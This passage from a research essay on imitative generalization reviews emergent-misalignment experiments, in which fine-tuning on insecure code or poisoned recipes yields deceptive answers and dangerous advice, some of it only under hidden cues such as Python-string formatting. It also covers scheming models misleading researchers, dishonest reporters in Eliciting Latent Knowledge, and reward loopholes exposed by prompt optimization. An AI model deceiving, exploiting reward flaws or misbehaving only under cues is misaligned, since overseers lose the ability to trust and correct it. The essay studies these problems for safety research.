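Cohen and Hutter also consider the possibility that a network contains an agent that imitates people during training in order to do something else later. They have two objections. First, the agent exists only because it helps the network predict, and it can do that without believing in a world that goes on after the current prediction. Second, some other part of the network must be computing what a person would do, and during training the agent only approves that part's output every time. Training should therefore replace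 the agent with something simpler, or put its parameters to better use. They put less weight on this second objection than on arguments that hold for any type of network, and admit that it becomes more complicated when the imitating part and the agent share parameters.

This is good news for the last step of imitative generalization, in which a model imitates people who have read Z*. It applies much less to the other steps, because the search for Z* is optimization and, in the larger version, the debaters are trained to win. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with systems that plan over the long term to be as competent as possible, and they consider those systems a serious danger. Their conclusion is also only about extinction, so an imitator could be safe in that sense and still give thousands of wrong answers.

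It also doesn't settle much about the language models people use now. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all the leading ones as reinforcement learning agents, trained to earn reward, with a penalty for straying too far from a model that only predicts.

### How current models generalize

Christiano's fear that networks generalize in ways people would reject was mostly theoretical in 2020. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an example, which they called emergent misalignment. They took a language model that already behaved well and trained it further on a small dataset (fine-tuning) to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then began to give deceptive answers and dangerous advice in conversations unrelated to code.

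Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested the more realistic case where bad code makes up only part of the training data. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation, then asked it eight open-ended questions 100 times each, using three training runs. In ordinary conversation, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when the researchers added an instruction to format each answer as a Python string, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the mixture. In another experiment, 20% of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were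 misaligned.

Some of this resembles human thinking. A person who learned that a programmer was secretly planting flaws might also distrust his advice on other subjects. But it is much harder to see why anyone would expect him to turn malicious whenever he had to put quotation marks around his answer.

The experiment also bears on the dispute about random checks. The ordinary test questions did not reveal the problem because they lacked the cue, which could appear when people use the model. Random checks of real use would include the cue as often as it occurs there, which might be rarely. If one question in 1,000 contained the cue, and the model got 22.3% of those questions wrong, 1,000 random checks would still have about an 80% chance of finding none of these errors.

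Bad behavior seems to spread most to prompts that the network treated as similar to the harmful training data before fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) took 822 prompts and measured how far each lay from that data in the original model's internal activations. They then fine-tuned the model and had another model score how harmful its answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07. Averaging over groups of up to 20 prompts and reporting the layer with the strongest correlation probably make the −0.73 look stronger than it is, but the difference from before fine-tuning is large.

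Format also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. People would mostly draw the same lesson from both versions.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked more directly for the influence of the earlier model. They could predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in how well the fine-tuned model behaved on a prompt from the earlier model's activations on that prompt alone. The fine-tuning data accounted for some of the rest. They also varied the schedule that sets the size of each training step, and found no run that fitted the narrow data equally well and behaved appreciably better elsewhere. Adjusting the training procedure may be a weak way to change how a network generalizes, at least in the settings they tried.

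These results support the first part of Christiano's argument. The training data did not determine how the network would behave on new prompts. That depended partly on which prompts the network treated as similar, sometimes in ways people would not endorse. The results give little support to the second part, in which a good predictor is an agent with a goal of its own. The researchers put the bad behavior into the training data themselves, and the models did not try to hide it until it mattered. Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models that were only told to act evil. The instructed models showed no consistent link between distance and harmfulness, which counts against the popular idea that fine-tuning gives a model a generally evil character.

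The effect is also less stable than the early reports suggested. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. As few as 40 safe examples seemed to stop the misbehavior, and a second round of risky advice had little effect. Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, a second round of risky advice made the model misbehave again. This is a reason to distrust exact percentages from such studies. It also fits Christiano's complaint, since a person learning to give financial advice would ignore the length of the answers.

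None of these experiments compares an ordinary network with people who use a Z*, so they don't show whether imitative generalization would do better. There may also be more direct ways to make a network's measure of similarity like people's. Lampinen and Greff (2025) report in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* that reorganizing a vision model's representations of images to better match how people group them can make the model more robust and reliable.

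### How human-like an AI has to be

In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, questioned how human-like an AI must be to be safe. He was responding to the argument in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods will produce AI with strange, alien motives, and that a superintelligence with such motives will be fatal. Carlsmith found the first claim plausible, but argued that alien motives imply only that the AI will behave strangely on some unfamiliar inputs. Those are not necessarily the inputs that matter, and the strange behavior need not involve seizing power. Image classifiers, for example, make mistakes on adversarial examples that no person would make, but they handle most new pictures decently.

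He also saw reasons to expect AI to be more humanlike than the book predicts. Language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, so human concepts can shape their motives. He thought emergent misalignment was an example of this, in which a model trained to write bad code takes on the character of someone who would write it. The results of Li and colleagues cast doubt on this as a full explanation, though a model could still acquire a character that appears only in certain contexts, as Dubiński and colleagues suggest.

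If Carlsmith is right, Christiano asked for more than is necessary. Christiano wanted a prior so good that nothing inside the network could improve on it, whereas Carlsmith would settle for AI that follows instructions safely and is trustworthy enough to help build its successors. Carlsmith thinks researchers can learn how models generalize by training them in one setting and testing them in another. He concedes that this fails if a model is scheming, because it would then try to mislead the researchers.

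In the discussion afterwards, an audience member suggested that image classifiers are a reassuring example only because they don't search. Two people who agree about everyday choices may disagree sharply about the best option among billions, because a search turns up strange cases on which their values differ. Carlsmith agreed that generalization becomes more worrying under intense search. Imitative generalization relies on such a search to find the Z that people and their imitators rate most highly.

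## Can the background knowledge be found, read and judged?

Z has to meet three requirements. It must be able to hold whatever a neural network could learn from D, or a system trained in the ordinary way will do better. Finding it must take about as much computation as training that network. People, with any AI help they have, must be able to use it and judge how plausible it is. A network's weights meet the first two requirements and a short breed guide meets the third, but nobody has found a form that meets all three. Barnes considers this the core difficulty, and describes imitative generalization as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

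### Instructions in words

The simplest form for Z is ordinary text. People can read it, and if there is too much of it, they can use debate to find the passages that matter for a given question.

Text is hard to search, though. Engineers training a network can calculate which small change to each weight would improve the score, and make all the changes at once. They can't do this with sentences, because there is nothing halfway between "wolf" and "fox". Barnes would get around this by training a model to propose changes the way people do, but she told Filan that one of the modifications needed to make the method practical might "actually break everything".

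Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. Even with dog breeds, showing someone a few photos probably works better than a description, because much of the recognition is unconscious. Diagrams would help, since people are good at visual recognition. They would help much less with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes into which proteins fold. Barnes expected that a written version of everything AlphaFold has learned would be hopelessly inefficient to search for, and that readers would not understand it at all.

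A very short text that tells people to run a particular large neural network and copy its output would score very well. People who follow it do as well on D as the network does, but on D* they are trusting the same opaque network that the method was supposed to replace.

The human prior is meant to count against this Z, but it can't rule it out alone. Suppose D has a million examples. The network gives each correct answer a probability of 0.99, and people using the best readable guide give it 0.98. The network then scores higher by 1,000,000 × ln(0.99/0.98), or about 10,150. To cancel that lead, people would have to judge the guide more than 10⁴⁴⁰⁰ times as plausible as the instruction to copy the network. Nobody has grounds for that much confidence, so the readable guide can outscore that instruction only if it predicts almost exactly as well as the network.

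Barnes's goal is that if any structure inside the network could be brought out and shown to people, a Z that shows it should beat one that amounts to an instruction to trust the black box. She thought this "sort of doable" but very confusing. In the same conversation, in April 2021, she said that she and her colleagues had nothing in mind that seemed likely to work. She said the idea only seemed to point in the right direction, and that some completely impractical versions of it would do roughly the right thing. She described Christiano as "vaguely optimistic" that something would work out.

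### A network with labels

Barnes's other form for Z is a neural network with written notes on what its parts do. One note might say that one neuron responds to dogs' ears, and another that the final neuron indicates a husky. The search adjusts the weights and the notes together. People judge how plausible the combination is and use it to predict the answers in D, assuming the notes are true.

The search can start from a network already trained on D, which provides useful features and leaves much less text to write. People also don't have to understand every part of the network. Barnes imagines a blind person labeling photos. With only text instructions, they would have to work through each picture pixel by pixel, calculating where the edges are. If they had a network with labeled detectors for floppy ears, tails and fluffy coats, they could reason about the dog without calculating the edges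 themselves.

This only helps if the labels are true. The data reveal some false labels. If the notes call a boat detector "pointy ears", people who rely on that label will get the dogs wrong, and the score will fall. But if the notes call a snow detector "husky", people who trust the label will do just as well as they would with a true one, because every husky in D stands on snow.

Here people have to catch the mistake when they assign the prior. They can look at what feeds into the supposed husky detector. If it responds to white areas at the bottom of the picture and takes no input from ears, tail or coat, they can see this is an implausible way to recognize a dog and give the combination a low prior. The search then favors a network whose husky detector depends on parts of the dog.

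The check relies on the labels lower down being correct. If the notes also call the snow detector "fluffy coat", the husky detector appears to have a sensible input. An image of a short-haired greyhound on snow would show that the label is wrong, if D contains one. Otherwise people have to examine the inputs to the mislabeled detector, and then the inputs to those, until they reach something they can recognize without a label. Barnes says she does not know what sort of notes would let people understand a computation well enough to use all its knowledge or judge its plausibility.

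It is also unclear why the annotated network should score higher than the bare instruction to copy it. The two can make identical predictions, and then only the prior distinguishes them. But if Prior(Z) is the probability that everything in Z is true, adding notes cannot raise it, because the annotated version makes every claim the bare one makes, plus others. The annotated version can score higher only if people treat the notes as evidence about whether to trust the network, and not just as further claims that might be false.

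Barnes notes that this form of the method is close to Microscope AI, an idea from Chris Olah, who studies the internal workings of neural networks. In Microscope AI, researchers train a network, study what it has learned and apply that knowledge themselves instead of using the network directly. They don't have to deploy anything resembling an agent, and they can inspect each piece of knowledge before relying on it. The main difference is that Microscope AI trains a network first and then tries to make it readable, whereas imitative generalization searches among candidates that are readable from the start. Both fail if no readable version of the network's knowledge exists.

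Some early evidence suggested that people can gain knowledge from neural networks. The team that built OpenAI Microscope, a collection of images showing what the neurons and layers of several vision networks respond to, learned a lot from it about telling dog breeds apart. This is encouraging, but it comes from vision, where people need the least help.

### Judging a long list of claims

Even a Z that people can read may be too long for them to judge. A commenter on Barnes's post objected that people are bad at assigning priors even to fairly simple statements, and said this is the main reason they need science. The commenter could not see, even in theory, how anyone could assign a prior to a large set of claims, since any claim might interact with any other.

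Barnes replied that scientists mostly collect data and measure how well theories fit, which the method does too. Scientists still need a prior to choose among the infinitely many theories that fit. She also argued that people have no better prior than the one they reach with AI assistance, because they could adopt the network's prior if they preferred it. For long lists of claims, she again relied on comparisons between versions of Z, but was unsure how serious the problem would be in practice.

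Comparisons remove part of the difficulty. Suppose a change replaces sentence s with sentence t and leaves the rest of Z, called R, alone. Then

Prior(R and t) / Prior(R and s) = P(t|R) / P(s|R).

The probability of R cancels, so nobody has to estimate it. But Irving's doubt about Shah's protocol applies here too, because the judgment may depend on all of R.

The prior probability of Z depends heavily on how its claims are related. If Z consists of 1,000 independent statements and each is 99% likely, the chance that they are all true is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If the statements are either all true or all false, the chance is 99%. The difference changes the score by about 10, as much as three or four of the photos of poodles on snow in the earlier example. With a million statements, the difference grows to about 10,000, so a mistake about dependence could outweigh thousands of photos.

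Irving, Shah and Hubinger looked for a way around this in *Learning the smooth prior*. Irving observes that people form overall opinions of complicated things such as books, and support those opinions with arguments that use only a few statements at a time. So perhaps each statement in Z depends on only a few others, and a judge who knows those can ignore the rest.

He gives a reason to doubt this when a model produces Z on demand. Many such models turn a short list of numbers into a sentence, and a small change in the numbers usually makes a small change in the sentence. Moving gradually from the numbers for "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" to those for "Ripe tomatoes are usually red" might first change "large" to "big", or make the husky a close relative of wolves. Each sentence is strongly related to the ones beside it, but the first and last are unrelated.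 Smaller steps give every sentence more close neighbors, so no small set of them captures everything it depends on. There is also no natural place to divide the chain into separate topics.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that Bowman and colleagues had already done this with a real model in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015). The intermediate sentences were nearly always grammatical and often stayed on the same topic for a while, but the model also produced "i can't do it" immediately followed by "i can do it". If Z contains both as plain assertions, its prior is zero. Each statement in Z could have a probability attached instead, but then the judge has to combine those probabilities too.

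Irving next asked whether people could work out the prior of the whole from the probabilities of all small groups of statements. *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows with a four-sided die that this can't be right as it stands. Consider three statements about one roll:

- In the first case, they say that the result is in {1, 2}, in {1, 3} and in {1, 4}.
- In the second case, they say that it is in {1, 2}, in {1, 3} and in {2, 3}.

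In both cases, each statement has a probability of 1/2, and any two are both true with a probability of 1/4. But in the first case all three are true whenever the die shows 1, which has a probability of 1/4, while in the second they can never all be true. Someone who knew only about the pairs couldn't tell these cases apart, and might also guess that all three are true with a probability of 1/8, which would be correct if the statements were independent.

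Larger groups don't solve the problem. If the number of true statements in a set of ten is always even, but nothing else links them, any nine look like independent fair coin tosses, and all ten are true with probability 1/512. If the number is always odd, any nine look the same as before, but the ten are never all true.

Real background knowledge is unlikely to follow such a pattern by accident. But a debater could look for one and cite only true facts about small groups to support a false conclusion about the whole. Shah thought the scheme would need some way to block such arguments where the shortcut fails. It would also be enough if every misleading argument had a fairly simple rebuttal that an honest debater could find. Irving wanted to understand how the shortcut fails, so that engineers would know how large a safety margin to leave.

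### From a readable library to honest answers

Within about a year of "Learning the prior", Christiano had moved from the library towards a Z built more like a trained network. A network's weights are already a compressed version of D, and Z only has to compete with those weights, so he expected Z to be about the same size as them. He worried that finding a form of the weights that people could reason with was very hard, and maybe "just a reframing of the original problem".

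Christiano decided to start with the case where people have plenty of time to study such a Z in detail, and expected the case with limited time to be straightforward after that. Having enough time is already a large assumption. A model with eight billion parameters, small by current standards, takes up about 16 gigabytes. Reading that much English text would take around 20 years without sleep, and a network's weights are far harder to follow than English.

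Irving came to a similar view in 2022, calling a Z made of weights a likely endpoint. *Notes on Learning the Prior* observes that imitative generalization might then reduce to a version of Microscope AI. Its author was unsure whether to give up on the scheme and work directly on reading networks, but found the questions about judging Z more fundamental with further thought.

In several posts in May and June 2021, Christiano worked on his earlier problem of M* and the instrumental policy, which is how to train a model to answer questions honestly instead of predicting what people would say. He now looked for ways to make training favor honest answers within one network, without first turning all its knowledge into something people could use. In December 2021, he published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault,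 and a thief may have tampered with the camera. An honest "reporter" uses the AI system's knowledge to say whether the diamond is still there, while a dishonest one says whatever a person watching the camera would believe.

Imitative generalization fits one of the strategies in that report, in which people adopt the AI's model of the world so that they know what it knows. The objection is that the model may have no part that corresponds to a diamond. If it describes the vault only as an arrangement of atoms, people could learn to predict every camera image with it and still not know which arrangements count as the diamond being there. So a Z could pass every test on D without answering the question people wanted to ask. Barnes's dog example doesn't show this difficulty, because the answers in D are already names of breeds.

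The two lines of work may still depend on each other. In a comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving argued that if some of what a network knows is statistical, then explaining it to people will always require simplifying it somewhat. He saw two ways to remain safe. The simplified probabilities might be close enough to what the network knows that the difference fits within the safety margin. Or something like *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* might succeed, and engineers could restrict the network to acting only on knowledge that people can read.

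### What optimized prompts show

Language models have since made it much easier to search for useful text. *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026) uses a method called GEPA to improve a system prompt, the instructions a language model receives before each task. One model attempts tasks under the current prompt, and each attempt gets a reward. A second model reads the tasks, attempts and rewards, and writes a better prompt. The process repeats, keeping the prompts that get the highest rewards. In June 2026, a commenter on the paper linked it to Barnes's post.

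GEPA is relevant because it stores what it learns in words. Ordinary reinforcement learning might teach a model to exploit a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task, and the only record would be in its weights. *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* argues that with GEPA, any strategy has to appear in the prompt, probably in plain English. The researchers tried this in three settings. According to the abstract, published by MATS, a research training program, they could delete descriptions of unwanted behavior from the finished prompt, and the model then behaved better and kept its legitimate performance gains.

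That tests one part of imitative generalization. A search found text that improved performance, people could pick out what they objected to, and the model largely stopped using it afterwards. It only partly tests the human prior, which in Christiano's scheme would count against a suspicious rule throughout the search. In GEPA, prompts are selected by reward alone, and people correct the winning prompt at the end. If the reward strongly favors a loophole, the search may keep refining the loophole and never find the honest strategy that would have come second.

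The abstract also suggests that searching over text takes extra work. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a "teacher" model to guide the search, aiming to combine the performance of reinforcement learning with the readability of prompts. They also needed a way to shorten the optimized prompts, which picked up distracting and unhelpful instructions that made them harder to understand. A human prior would discourage this clutter, since every unnecessary claim makes Z less plausible.

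The biggest difference between Christiano's scheme and GEPA is who uses the text. In Christiano's scheme, it is a person, or a model trained only to imitate that person. In GEPA, it is an ordinary language model, which may respond to a prompt in ways no person would. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, merely asking for answers in the form of a Python string brought out bad behavior. Reading a prompt and finding nothing wrong with it therefore gives only limited evidence about what the model will do.

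Most of the knowledge also remains in the network. A 2,000-word prompt is about 12 kilobytes, less than a millionth of the 16 gigabytes in an eight-billion-parameter model. The prompt can record a new trick for a task, but the language, the facts and most of the skills were already in the model's weights. Prompt optimization makes only what it adds readable, whereas imitative generalization was supposed to do this for everything a network could learn from D.

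Researchers who study how people learn concepts have come closer to Christiano's scoring rule. In one of their models, a language model proposes rules in plain English to explain a few examples, such as "powers of two" for 16, 8, 2 and 64. Each rule gets a weight based on how well it explains the examples and on a prior estimated from people's judgments. This tests whether a computer can learn a humanlike prior over written hypotheses and combine it with data. But the rules are a few words long, people could have thought of them without help, and the researchers aim to predict what people will conclude, even when those conclusions are wrong.
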